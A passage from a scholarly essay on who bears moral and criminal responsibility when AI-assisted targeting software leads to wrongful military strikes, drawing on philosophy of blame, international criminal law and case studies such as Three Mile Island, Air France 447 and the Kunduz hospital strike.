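The commentary proposes using AI for some of this work, as a critic that tests each recommendation against legal, ethical and strategic objections. That could help reviewers keep up, for instance by showing that a suspect's phone has also been in a dozen other houses with generators. But a critic that relies on the same phone records may repeat the same mistake, and the reviewer would then have even less reason to doubt the recommendation because two systems agree on it.

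### When the reviewer could not have done better

Suppose the 20-second reviewer did everything his orders allowed and approved the 95 wrong targets. Even the half-hour review would have missed 40 of them, so neither he nor the officer who set the pace is to blame for failing to catch those, although whoever put the software into service may be to blame for the errors. The reviewer could not have caught the other 55 in 20 seconds, but someone decided against a slower review that would have caught them.

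If the officer who set the pace knew that one nomination in ten was wrong, he could predict roughly how many wrong people the review would let through, though not which ones. He is to blame unless the urgency of the attacks justified that many deaths. If he did not know the error rate, he should have asked for it before letting anyone approve targets that fast. Kahn and colleagues similarly write that if procedures tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the cause lies in decisions made high up in the organisation, not in the operator's automation bias.

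Investigators could often work out which group a death belongs to. They could give the file to a new reviewer, allow him half an hour and only the information available on the day of the strike, and see whether he approves the target. They would have to hide the outcome from him, because people who know that a strike killed the wrong man find the warning signs much more easily.

The reviewer may still deserve some blame for things other than the checking itself. If the form said "verified" and he signed it after confirming only that the target was a man, he made a false statement that others relied on. He could also have told his superiors that the review was worthless. How much blame he deserves depends on what would have happened to him if he had refused and whether he had reason to think anyone would listen. Sterz and colleagues allow both the overseer and the organisation using the system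 to be responsible for the same harm, so blaming the officer who set the pace does not automatically clear the reviewer.

Sometimes the enemy, not any policy, determines how long a crew has to decide. The Patriot crew had one minute because, if the missile warning had been real, waiting could have killed them. The people who trained them, connected their battery to headquarters and chose its default settings had months to do so. An investigator should look for fault in those earlier choices. If they were reasonable, the Tornado crew's deaths may have been an accident for which nobody was to blame.

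Reviewers' feelings are an unreliable guide to how much control they have. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment on human oversight that involved a drone crash. Participants who had no meaningful choice felt that they knew less and had less to do with causing the crash than participants who had one. Their feeling was reasonable, since they had less influence over the outcome. But a reviewer with plenty of time and good evidence might feel just as detached after years of approving whatever the software recommends, and he would still be to blame for not reading a file.

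## How responsibility is shared among many people

A reviewer who has 20 seconds per target and the officer who set that pace can both be to blame for the same death. Many other people contribute to a strike too. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson (1980) argued that when many officials contribute to a decision in many ways, it is difficult to hold any of them morally responsible for it. He called this the problem of many hands.

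People often confuse two claims about shared responsibility. One is that blame is hard to find, because outsiders cannot tell who did what. The other is that blame shrinks, so that each of six people deserves less of it than one person acting alone would. Good records and a determined investigator can make blame easier to find, but if blame shrinks, even a perfect investigation of the car strike would find six people who each deserve very little.

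### Finding the people responsible

Thompson, a political theorist, would ask whether each person's acts or omissions helped to cause the outcome, and whether that person acted under compulsion or in ignorance. He rejects the two usual answers, which are to blame whoever is at the top or the organisation as a whole. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, Thompson (2014) observes that a leader who publicly "takes responsibility" typically suffers few consequences, and that the gesture often cuts short the search for others who were responsible. Blaming only the organisation treats all its members alike, whatever each of them did.

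Whether an investigator can identify who is responsible depends on how the outcome is described. It may be impossible to name one person who caused "the environmental harm from a massive oil spill", but much easier to name the people who skipped the usual safety precautions when drilling the well. An inquiry into the car strike would get further by asking who passed on a phone match without an error rate than by asking who killed the family. Thompson also does not always accept ignorance as an excuse, because some faults are so common in organisations that any competent official should expect them, even if they cannot predict which subordinate will make which mistake.

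Thompson's example of an inquiry that didn't do this is the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, which deliberately avoided blaming individuals. The commission reported that "information was not shared" but did not identify who had failed to share it. He argues that this omission also weakened its proposals for reform, because nobody can redesign a job without knowing what the person who held it did and what else they could have done.

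Thompson concedes that even after a thorough search for the individuals responsible, the harm may seem much greater than all their faults combined, as it did in the 1987 ferry disaster.

### Whether blame shrinks as people are added

In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern offer a way to calculate how responsible one person's act was for an outcome. They find the smallest number of other things that would have had to be different for the outcome to depend on that act alone. If this number is k, the degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1). An act that did not help cause the outcome has a degree of 0.

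In an election won 11–0, five other voters would have had to switch, making it 6–5, before one voter's switch could change the winner. So k is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. In an election won 6–5, any of the six winning voters could have changed the result alone, so k is 0 and each of them has a degree of 1.

The same calculation gives very different results for the car strike, depending on the rule for stopping it:

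| Rule | Other changes needed (k) | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the six people can stop the strike | 0 | 1 each |
| Two of the six must object | 1 | 1/2 each |
| Five people vote, three approvals are enough, and all five approve | 2 | 1/3 each |
| The same vote, but only three approve | 0 | 1 for each approver, 0 for each objector |

In the story, each of the six people had some chance to stop the strike. If each could have done so alone, all six have a degree of responsibility of 1, and adding a seventh person with the same power would not lower anyone's degree. The degrees add up to six because they are not shares of a fixed total. A person's degree is lower under a rule that lets others approve the strike without that person's agreement. A military that wants to keep its officers responsible should therefore give each reviewer a veto and be wary of committees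 that can outvote a doubter.

A lower degree of responsibility probably doesn't mean less guilt. Suppose a second drone crew was ready to fire if the first refused. Chockler and Halpern have a similar case, in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's hits first. Her degree of responsibility is 1/2 if the only relevant alternative is that Billy doesn't throw. It rises to 1 if the model also allows for Billy throwing and missing, which they think may be unreasonable because his aim is perfect. Under the first model, the crew that fired also has a degree of 1/2. But few people would say that a murderer is half as guilty because an armed accomplice stood behind him.

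Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that their definitions leave out intentions and the alternatives open to a person, both of which matter to morality. Even a degree of responsibility of 1 doesn't prove guilt. The lawyer who reviewed the car strike could have a degree of 1 because an objection would have stopped it, and still have had no reason to object.

How responsibility is shared also depends on what counts as a cause. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a refined definition of causation that accounts for what is normal or typical, since this is known to affect what people call a cause. If the analyst skipped a required check while the pilot followed an ordinary order, most people will name the analyst first, although the strike needed both.

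### How blame thins out when knowledge is divided

Chockler and Halpern measure blame separately from responsibility, because a person can cause a death without any reason to expect it. They take each situation the person considered possible before acting, multiply the degree of responsibility in that situation by its probability, and add up the results. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one rifle has live bullets and nobody knows which. The man with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the other nine have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

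A person's degree of blame can depend on whether we judge them by what they believed or by what they should have known. A doctor who has never heard that a drug is dangerous for patients with high blood pressure has a degree of blame of 0, given what he believed when he prescribed it. If the danger is well documented, a lawyer can argue that the doctor should have known about it and checked the patient's blood pressure. His degree of blame is high if we judge him by what he would have known after doing so.

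In the car strike, the commander may have believed that the match was certain, which makes his degree of blame 0. But if he should have asked about errors, and would have learned that one match in ten was wrong, it is 0.1. This figure measures the risk he should have seen, not whether the military advantage justified taking it.

When several people each hold part of a warning, each may bear very little blame. Suppose the analyst knows that the phone was at both houses during working hours, the targeteer has read that both houses had lost power, and an engineer at the company that made the software knows that it confuses suspects with tradesmen. Anyone who had all three facts would put the chance of a mistake at 60 per cent, but each person, knowing only one, puts it at 5 per cent. Even if each could have stopped the strike alone, each has a degree of blame of only 0.05, whereas one person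 with all three facts would have had 0.6.

So the number of people doesn't by itself reduce blame, but dividing the knowledge among them can. If a senior officer arranged the work so that nobody saw all three facts, and should have realised that this was dangerous, that officer is to blame for the arrangement. But organisations often grow by accident, so there may be no such officer. Thompson proposes appointing people to monitor an organisation's structure and correct or report its defects. If they neglect this duty, others will know whom to blame next time, even when many people contributed to the failure. Thompson admits that it is ironic to address the problem of many hands by adding more people.

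### Developers and contractors

Besides the six people who handled the target, others made choices that led to the strike. They wrote the matching software, chose the data it learned from, tested it, sold it and put it into service. None of them knew the electrician existed, but they may have known much more than the analyst about how often the software was wrong.

If a warning from the contractor would have led the analyst to find a second source and save the family, the contractor's silence has a degree of responsibility of 1, the same as the pilot's. If the defence ministry would have ignored the warning, saving the family would also have required a different decision by the ministry, so the contractor's degree falls to 1/2.

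A contractor can more easily foresee that a series of strikes will include a wrongful attack than that any particular strike will be one. If one in ten target matches is wrong, an analyst looking at a single match faces a 10 per cent chance of error. Over 100 independent strikes, if nobody catches the errors, the chance of at least one wrongful attack is 1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰, or more than 99.99 per cent. A company that knows both figures can't say that it foresaw no deaths, even if it did not foresee a particular one.

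The company has a better defence if it sold the software to suggest leads, disclosed the error rate, and warned against choosing targets without other evidence. Officials who ignored the warning would then be to blame. The company's defence is weaker if it hid poor test results to win the contract. Often one company labels the data, another trains the model and a third connects it to the military's systems, so the others may never learn of a problem that one of them knows about. A contract can reduce this danger by naming a person at each company who must report errors, and an officer who must act on the reports.

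### Outcomes for which no one is responsible

In *Voids or Fragmentation*, Braham and van Hees examine whether decision procedures can avoid responsibility voids, which are outcomes that result from several people's actions but for which none of those people is responsible. On their account, someone is responsible for an outcome if they can act autonomously, their conduct contributed to the outcome, and they had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to contribute to it. A bank teller who could have stopped a robbery only by risking his life is not responsible for it.

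In one of their examples, two friends arrange to meet but forget to agree on which of two equally likely venues to use, and each goes to a different one. Neither is responsible for the missed meeting, because neither could have made it less likely by choosing the other venue. A targeting staff could fail in the same way if it kept two equally approved databases. One officer might record a warning about the electrician in one database while a second officer searches the other, and neither would have had a reason to choose differently. A rule requiring everyone to use the same database would prevent this.

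A void can also arise if everyone has a justified but false belief that rules out what actually happens. This is unlikely in targeting, since every military knows that it sometimes identifies the wrong person, and no analyst can justifiably put the chance of a mistake at zero. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) called general claims that individual responsibility falls short in joint action "too quick". They are more cautious in the later paper, saying that their earlier reasons for thinking voids unlikely hold for committees but are not very convincing elsewhere.

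Their main result is a theorem that no decision procedure can be dictator-free, complete and uniform at once. A procedure is dictator-free if nobody can force every possible outcome whatever the others do. It is complete if it never produces a void, and uniform if everyone who is responsible for any feature of the outcome is responsible for exactly the same features.

A commander usually isn't a dictator in this sense, because he can forbid the car strike but can't make it happen if the pilot refuses to fire. A chain of command must therefore allow either some voids or some division of responsibility, in which people answer for different features of the same outcome. The theorem shows only that this happens in some possible course of events, not that any particular strike leaves a void.

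Braham and van Hees think it is better to accept divided responsibility than outcomes for which no one is responsible, and armies already divide it. The analyst can answer for the identification, the lawyer for the legal advice, and the crew for whether anyone looked in the vehicle's back seat. The drawback is that outsiders must compare different faults, and each person can argue that someone else's was worse.

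The theorem also assumes, for simplicity, that every alternative open to people is reasonable, which may not hold in war. Refusing every uncertain strike would make it less likely that anyone helped to kill the wrong man, but it could leave a real bomb-maker free to kill. If refusing was unreasonable for all six people, and nobody had failed earlier, the strike could still leave a responsibility void.

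### An impossibility theorem for human and machine groups

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, make a stronger claim. They argue that when humans and sufficiently autonomous machines influence one another, no scheme that assigns responsibility to individuals can satisfy four conditions:

- Attributability: only those who causally affected the outcome bear responsibility for it.
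- Foreseeability: nobody's share exceeds the probability with which they could have predicted the outcome.
- Non-vacuity: at least one party bears more than a trivial share.
- Completeness: the shares add up to exactly 1.

The proof assumes a feedback loop in which a machine's output affects a person whose response affects the machine, and it assumes that the machines in the loop are highly autonomous. Tibebu and Shemtaga measure a machine's autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1, which represent how often it acts outside what its supervisor would approve and how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. The lowest product among the machines in the loop, A, limits how well anyone in the loop can predict the result, so nobody's share of responsibility can exceed 1 − A. If the loop has n members, their shares total at most n × (1 − A), which is less than 1 whenever A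 is greater than 1 − 1/n.

With three members, the threshold is about 0.67. If A is 0.7, each member can bear at most 0.3 of the responsibility, or 0.9 in total, so at least a tenth belongs to nobody. Tibebu and Shemtaga say that more audits or oversight can't fix this unless they also make the machines less autonomous. They tested the theorem on 3,000 computer-generated groups and the mathematics worked as expected, but they acknowledge that this does not show whether the model fits real systems.

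Most strikes with a human in the loop don't meet the theorem's conditions. In the car strike, information went from the software to the analyst to the crew, and none returned to the software before the missile landed. Tibebu and Shemtaga say that such one-way arrangements remain governable no matter how autonomous the machine is. There would be a feedback loop if a drone swarm adjusted to its operator's reactions during an attack, or if software rescored phones each time an analyst approved one. Even then, A may be low. If the software's beliefs are 0.9 independent but its supervisor would reject only a fifth of its proposals, A is 0.18, below the threshold of 0.5 for a loop of two.

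That low figure could be misleading, however, because Tibebu and Shemtaga suggest estimating it from records of approvals and rejections. An officer who approves everything within 20 seconds would make the software look perfectly obedient, even though nobody is controlling it.

The completeness condition, which requires shares of responsibility to add up to 1, is also hard to accept. If two people plan a murder and carry it out together, each can be wholly guilty. Tibebu and Shemtaga defend the condition partly by pointing out that courts can hold each of several defendants liable for the whole of an indivisible harm. But that is a reason to think that the shares need not add up to 1. Blame has no fixed total, unlike compensation, which has to match the victim's loss. The condition also rules out blameless accidents by definition, because it requires someone to bear responsibility for every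 outcome.

The conditions can conflict even without a feedback loop. Suppose each of the six people in the car strike knew there was a one in ten chance of killing the wrong man. The foreseeability condition limits each person's share of responsibility to 0.1, so the six shares total at most 0.6. Giving the software another 0.1 would still leave 0.3 unassigned. Tibebu and Shemtaga avoid this by assuming that the contributors' predicted probabilities add up to at least 1. That assumption is false of ordinary risk-taking, such as speeding past a school. The theorem is therefore more a result about its own definition of responsibility than about the people who approve strikes.

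### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the phrase "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame when an automated system they had little control over fails. The phrase refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but in Elish's use the operator takes the blame and so protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators thought it had closed because of a light in the control room, which showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. They misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. A presidential commission called their actions the major factor in the accident, but also criticised their training, their written procedures and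 the design of the control room. Thirteen months before the accident, after a similar incident elsewhere, an engineer at the company that supplied the reactor had warned colleagues that operators needed clearer instructions, but the company's customers never received them.

Her other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. One of the pilots pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift, and the crew never recovered. Much of the press coverage focused on the pilots' mistakes. Elish points out that automation had left pilots with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, then returned control to them when flying was hardest.

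The operator who takes the blame for an automated system's failure is sometimes partly at fault. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona. The safety driver had been watching a show on her phone, and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. But the software had failed to recognise Herzberg as a pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. The driver deserved some of the blame, but probably not all the criminal punishment.

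The demoted sensor operator in the car strike is a clearer scapegoat, since the camera could not show the passengers. Investigators are likely to start with the crew because the video records what the crew did, while no comparable recording exists of the meeting where officials decided not to test the software.

Experiments suggest that ordinary people also tend to favour the machine when assigning blame. In *Drivers Are Blamed More than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked participants about imaginary crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. Participants put more blame on whichever had made a mistake, but when both had, they blamed the human more than the machine. The car strike resembles this last situation if the software produced a bad match and the analyst carelessly accepted it, so the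 public might be too easy on the software's maker. But the participants were judging cars, and military investigators can examine evidence that the participants didn't have.

People may judge soldiers differently because soldiers act under orders. In *AI in the Sky* (2019), Malle, Magar and Scheutz described a dilemma in which a missile strike on a terrorist compound would endanger a child, while cancelling it would risk a terrorist attack. The decision fell to a human drone pilot, an AI or an autonomous drone. Most participants thought each of them should launch, but they blamed the human pilot and the machines differently. The researchers suggest that people see a pilot as part of a chain of command that can justify a launch, and are less likely to see a machine that way.

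If so, the public may excuse a pilot who follows a bad order more readily than a safety driver who misses a pedestrian. That would protect some crews from becoming scapegoats, but it could also protect a crew that ignored a child on the screen. It wouldn't make anyone more likely to ask what the contractor knew.

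## What criminal law requires before anyone is guilty

A criminal court has to find each defendant guilty or not guilty, even though moral blame can come in small amounts. If prosecutors charged the commander who approved the car strike, they would have to prove that he did something the law prohibits (the actus reus) and did it with a guilty state of mind (the mens rea). The act is usually easy to prove with a human in the loop, because somebody approved the strike and somebody fired the missile. The case would depend on what the commander knew or suspected about the people in the car.

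### Where the law sets the threshold

Article 8 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), lists war crimes. A commander commits one if he intentionally directs an attack against civilians, and another if he launches an attack knowing that it will cause civilian harm clearly excessive in relation to the military advantage he expects. Under the Statute, the second crime applies only in wars between states, so it probably wouldn't cover a strike on an armed group.

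Article 30 requires the defendant to have acted with intent and knowledge, unless the Statute provides otherwise. He intends a consequence if he means to cause it or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Under Article 32, a mistake about the facts is a defence only if it means that he lacked the required state of mind. The mistake does not have to be reasonable. *“Mistakes” in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) points out that an officer who honestly but foolishly believes his targets are fighters lacks the intent the Statute requires.

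The tribunal that tried crimes from the Yugoslav wars of the 1990s set a lower threshold. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, prohibits "wilfully" making civilians the object of attack. In the 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, a general whose forces besieged Sarajevo, the trial judges held that "wilfully" covers recklessness but not negligence. They relied on the ICRC's commentary, which describes a reckless person as someone who is not certain of a result but accepts that it may happen.

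Military law differs from country to country. The British manual on the law of armed conflict cites the ICRC's wording with approval. Under the US Uniform Code of Military Justice, murder includes killing someone through an inherently dangerous act that shows wanton disregard for human life. American courts-martial can also try soldiers for involuntary manslaughter, negligent homicide and dereliction of duty, none of which requires an intent to kill.

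### The commander's four states of mind

The table shows how the commander would probably fare if he approved the same strike with different knowledge.

| What was in the commander's mind | Rome Statute | Yugoslavia tribunal | US military law |
|---|---|---|---|
| He knew that everyone in the car was a civilian | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty of murder |
| He suspected it and chose not to check | Probably not guilty | Guilty if he accepted a serious risk | Possibly guilty of murder or manslaughter |
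| It never occurred to him, but it should have | Not guilty | Probably not guilty | Possibly guilty of negligent homicide or dereliction of duty |
| He checked properly and was still wrong | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |

In the clearest case, the analyst calls to say that the driver is an electrician travelling with his family, and the commander lets the strike proceed to avoid admitting an error. The software's bad match doesn't excuse the commander, because he no longer believes it.

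The case changes if he still thinks the driver is the bomb-maker but knows that a woman and two children are in the car. He is then aiming at someone he believes is a lawful target, and he expects to kill three bystanders. Whether he is guilty now depends on proportionality, and the law sets no fixed ratio of civilian deaths to targets killed, so knowing that civilians will die is not always enough for guilt.

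### Suspicion without knowledge

Now suppose the analyst warns only that the phone might belong to a tradesman. The commander thinks this may well be right. He could ring somebody who knows the two houses, but he doesn't, because he wants the strike to happen.

A commander who suspects that civilians may die and refuses to check is probably guilty under the Galić standard but probably not under the Rome Statute, because his suspicion falls short of awareness that they will die. ICC judges disagreed on this at first. In the Lubanga case, a pre-trial chamber ruled in 2007 that knowingly accepting a risk could be enough. Another chamber rejected that reading in Bemba in 2009, noting that the treaty's drafters had considered recklessness and left it out, and the Appeals Chamber endorsed the Bemba ruling in 2014. Judges might still infer from the commander's refusal to check that he knew, but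 prosecutors would need evidence for that.

Hathaway and Khan argue that the ICC's threshold should not bind other courts. The ICC is a court of last resort for the gravest crimes and acts only when states fail to, so it makes sense that it would convict fewer people. Articles 10 and 22 of the Statute also provide that the Statute does not limit international law outside the ICC. Some scholars nevertheless treat Article 30 as the general rule for war crimes. Hathaway and Khan have the better reading of the text, but their reading helps victims only if national prosecutors are willing to charge their own country's officers.

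The American attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015 shows how liability can depend on which mental standard applies. A gunship killed 42 staff and patients. The military's investigation found human errors and equipment failures but no war crime, on the grounds that none of the personnel knew they were striking a hospital. That finding would probably end the case under the Rome Statute. Under the Galić standard, investigators would also have to ask what the personnel suspected. Alex Whiting, a scholar of international criminal law, thought the strike could be a war crime under that test. His model of a reckless attacker is a commander who has time to reflect and does not care whether the target is military. Three other lawyers, Sarah Knuckey, Anjli Parrin and Keerthana Nimmala, called on the government to explain which legal test it had used.

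It is also unclear how much suspicion amounts to recklessness. In its 2004 Blaškić appeal judgment, the Yugoslavia tribunal required a person who gives an order to be aware of a "substantial likelihood" that a crime will result, but did not name a percentage. A commander who knows that one phone match in ten is wrong may or may not meet that test. The Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal law, defines recklessness as consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, so the reason for the strike matters too. A one-in-ten chance of killing the wrong man might be justified if the bomb-maker was on his way to plant a bomb, but not if a patrol could arrest him the next morning.

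The legal scholar Jens David Ohlin worries that treating recklessness as intent would make lawful attacks criminal. Armies often attack a military target knowing that some bystanders will die, and if accepting those deaths counted as intending them, every such attack would be an attack on civilians. He would prefer that states create a separate crime of recklessly attacking civilians. Hathaway and Khan reply that the expected deaths of bystanders are a different issue. In the car strike, the commander can be reckless about whether the driver is a fighter, and a court could convict him of that without treating bystanders' deaths as intentional. Still, a separate crime would make this distinction explicit and the law clearer to soldiers.

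### Careless and reasonable mistakes

A careless commander does not suspect that the car holds civilians, although a competent officer would. Perhaps he skimmed past the part of his summary showing that the phone was at both houses only during working hours. He is not reckless, because he did not knowingly accept a risk.

During NATO's 1999 war against Yugoslavia, an American bomber destroyed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. According to the American account, which China and Serbia rejected, an outdated map led the crew to believe they were attacking a Yugoslav supply office. The international lawyer Marko Milanovic concludes that the mistake was honest but probably not reasonable, since there were plenty of ways to avoid it. An unreasonable mistake breaches the duty under international humanitarian law to take every feasible precaution, but not every breach of that law is a war crime. An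 honest mistake of this kind would not be one under the Rome Statute.

Milanovic contrasts this with another attack in the same war. A NATO pilot bombed a railway bridge without knowing that a train was about to cross, and hit the train. He saw that the bridge was still standing and dropped a second bomb, which also hit the train. Ten people died in the attack. The committee that reviewed it for the tribunal's prosecutor disagreed about whether dropping the second bomb was reckless, but agreed that the attack should not be investigated. The first bomb may well have been a reasonable mistake, but the pilot had reason to know about the train by the time he dropped the second, so his state of mind could have changed within moments.

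The commander's mistake in the car strike would be reasonable if he asked how reliable the match was, obtained a second source and had the car watched, and everything he learned pointed to the bomb-maker. If he also took every other feasible precaution, he probably broke no rule. A state may still offer the family money after such a strike as a gesture, without admitting liability.

National law can punish some careless killing, but American soldiers receive little guidance on when carelessness becomes criminal. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* prohibits "wanton disregard" for civilian casualties but adds that poor military judgement is not by itself a failure to take precautions. Hathaway and Khan found that the manual's 1,206 pages never directly address intent. They also know of no court that has held an American service member criminally responsible for a mistaken strike in the counterterrorism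 campaigns.

Ordinary murder law can be stricter. In 2014 separatists in eastern Ukraine shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 and killed all 298 people on board. In 2022 a Dutch court tried three men in their absence and convicted them of murder, even though the crew seemed to have taken the airliner for a military aircraft. The court reasoned that anyone who fires a missile at an aircraft means to kill the people inside, whether it is civilian or military. Prosecutors can rarely use this argument against a state's soldiers, who are normally immune from murder charges for lawful acts of war.

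### Command responsibility

Prosecutors might look above the commander to a general who put the phone-matching software into service without testing it. A superior can be guilty of crimes that he neither committed nor ordered, under a doctrine called command responsibility. In Article 28 of the Rome Statute, it has five elements for military commanders:

- Crime: forces under the superior committed a crime that the ICC can try.
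- Control: the superior had effective command or authority over those forces.
- Knowledge: the superior knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that they were committing the crime or about to.
- Failure: the superior did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish it, or to refer it for investigation.
- Result: the crime happened because the superior did not control the forces properly.

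The knowledge element looks promising for prosecutors because "should have known" is close to negligence, which is much easier to prove than intent. If the general had received complaints about false matches and left them unread, that might well satisfy the knowledge element.

To convict a commander under the doctrine of command responsibility, prosecutors must first show that a subordinate committed a crime. Software can't commit one because it has no guilty state of mind. It also isn't a subordinate whom a general can train, discipline or court-martial. Gerald Mako of Cambridge University writes in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that the doctrine was designed for human hierarchies and fails when applied to autonomous weapons.

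When a human is in the loop, the commander who approved the strike is certainly the general's subordinate, but he may not have committed a crime. If he honestly believed the match was correct, he is not guilty of attacking civilians, so the general had no crime to prevent. However careless the general is about the software, this doctrine does not make him guilty if the people below him are honestly mistaken.

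This gives superiors an incentive to keep their reviewers ignorant. A general whose reviewers know the software's error rate risks being held responsible if one of them approves a target in bad faith. If he tells them nothing, their ignorance protects both them and him. The law was written for cases in which a general's soldiers are murdering villagers, and there a rule against ignoring subordinates' crimes makes sense. It works poorly when the general's own choices keep his soldiers ignorant.

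Mako calls command responsibility a key mechanism for accountability and argues that a commander who deploys a weapon with serious and foreseeable defects could be liable for war crimes. That would be a sensible rule, but it treats the weapon as a subordinate, which he has already said the doctrine cannot do. Making the reckless deployment of an unreliable system a separate crime would be clearer, because prosecutors would then have to prove only what the commander did and knew.

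Existing law covers a general who knows the truth and uses other people's ignorance. Under Article 25 of the Rome Statute, someone can commit a crime through another person even if that person is innocent. If the general knew that the car belonged to an electrician and told the commander it was the bomb-maker's, the general would be guilty of the attack. But the general must have the full intent himself, so this rule does not cover carelessness.

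### Heller and Bo on unpunished mistakes

None of these obstacles is unique to AI. A soldier who misreads a map and kills a family has the same defence as a commander who trusts a bad phone match. Kevin Jon Heller starts from this point in his reply to those who object to autonomous weapons because nobody would answer for their errors. In *The Concept of “The Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), he argues that critics compare machines with an idealised soldier who sees accurately and reasons calmly, while real soldiers are biased, frightened and tired.

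In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), international law researcher Marta Bo sets out what this means for accountability. Heller argues that the law already leaves some deaths unpunished, such as when a reliable missile malfunctions or a soldier attacks a vehicle he sincerely takes for an enemy tank. In his view, an accountability gap created by autonomous weapons would be troubling only if it were larger than the one that exists with human soldiers. He expects it to be smaller because he thinks machines will eventually misidentify fewer targets.

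Bo accepts that human warfare has an accountability gap but does not think it is inevitable. She attributes the scarcity of prosecutions partly to laws that mainly punish intended harm. Governments have also lacked the political will to act on unintended harm, and many people believe that some mistakes are unavoidable. All of these could change. If states routinely fail to prosecute reckless officers, the number who go free is a poor standard for judging a new weapon.

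She also doubts that anyone can make the comparison. Few statistics exist on how often humans choose the wrong target, and a machine's accuracy in tests may not hold on a battlefield. Most importantly, militaries are combining people with software instead of replacing them. People shape the software, whose recommendations then influence officers' decisions. When the analyst in the car strike accepts a bad match, it makes little sense to ask whether the human or the machine made the mistake.

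Heller's rejoinder, *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), defends comparing autonomous weapons with human soldiers. He would allow such a weapon only in situations where it complies with the law at least as well as human soldiers do, and would require the state that wants to use it to prove this. He thinks weapons may meet this standard fairly soon in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in close fighting in dense cities. He argues that anyone who refuses even to make the comparison would have to reject a weapon that killed fewer civilians. He agrees that software such as Lavender is concerning, but says that whether such tools help or hinder good decisions is an empirical question.

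Heller is right that the comparison matters, and it is possible despite Bo's point about combined systems, because a military can compare similar strikes planned with and without the software. The lack of statistics is a reason to collect them. But fewer deaths and more accountability are different goals. Suppose teams without the software make 100 fatal mistakes, 10 of them reckless enough to prosecute, and teams with it make 60, all of them honest. The number of fatal mistakes that no court can punish falls from 90 to 60, which supports Heller, but their share of all fatal mistakes rises from 90 per cent to 100.

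Most people would choose the second army, and I see no good reason to disagree with them.

 Civilians would be safer with it, though bereaved families would have even less chance of seeing anyone convicted.

Bo wants the law to adapt. She predicts that courts will deal less with people who launch unlawful attacks and more with people who fail to supervise or stop them. Courts would then ask which risks each person could foresee and understand, instead of looking for an intent to kill civilians. Programmers might also be liable, although if a system is opaque, it could be impossible to prove that a particular design choice caused a death. When Bo wrote in 2025, nobody had yet faced prosecution for a war crime involving an autonomous weapon or AI-assisted targeting.

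### When the mistake lies in the system

Hathaway and Khan, a Yale law professor and an investigative reporter, found the same kinds of error recurring across more than 1,300 of the American military's own assessments of reported civilian casualties. The assessments, which Khan obtained by suing the Pentagon, cover airstrikes in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018. Staff misidentified targets, failed to detect civilians nearby, or did not foresee that a bomb would set off other explosives. Civilians also walked into the target area after the weapon's release, and planners misjudged how much harm a strike would do. Calling such a strike a "mistake" can therefore mislead, because the word suggests a single event that nobody could have expected.

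Each person involved in such a strike can find a reason to feel innocent. The targeteer may think the commander pressed for an unrealistically low casualty estimate, while the commander may think he acted on good information. Criminal courts reinforce this by examining one incident at a time. If a court considers only whether the commander knew a family was in the targeted car, it will not examine why the same error had happened twenty times before.

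An officer who knows the software's error rate can be almost certain that a long series of strikes will kill civilians. A prosecutor might argue that these deaths "will occur in the ordinary course of events", as Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires. The officer would answer that he aimed every strike at someone he believed was a fighter, and that any army in a long war knows it will sometimes hit the wrong people. That answer is probably good enough under the Statute. It is much weaker under a recklessness standard if he rejected an easy check that would have caught most of the errors.

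Khan took no part in the article's proposals for reform because of her role as a journalist, so they are Hathaway's alone. Hathaway argues that failing to take reasonable steps to find and learn from recurring errors is reckless. But often no single person has the job of fixing the system, and she doubts that convicting more individuals would reduce errors that come from faulty systems. She would rather enforce states' duty to correct them. Her proposals include having more people examine a target before a strike, assigning a team to argue against the identification, and holding targeteers to account if their casualty estimates are consistently wrong.

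### Making the state answer

A state owes reparation for its forces' unlawful strikes even if no soldier is guilty of a crime. If a commander carelessly failed to verify the target, the state has breached its duty of precaution, and nobody has to prove that he intended to kill civilians. Reparation can include compensation and an acknowledgement of the wrong. The Geneva Conventions also require the state to ensure that its forces obey the law, and to investigate and prosecute serious violations.

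Kuwali argues in *Accountability for Autonomous Lethality* that a state answers for its military's wrongful acts even when machines carry them out. Mako is less confident, and thinks an attack is difficult to attribute to a state if the weapon acted unpredictably. There is little reason for that doubt when a human is in the loop, because an officer of the state approved the attack.

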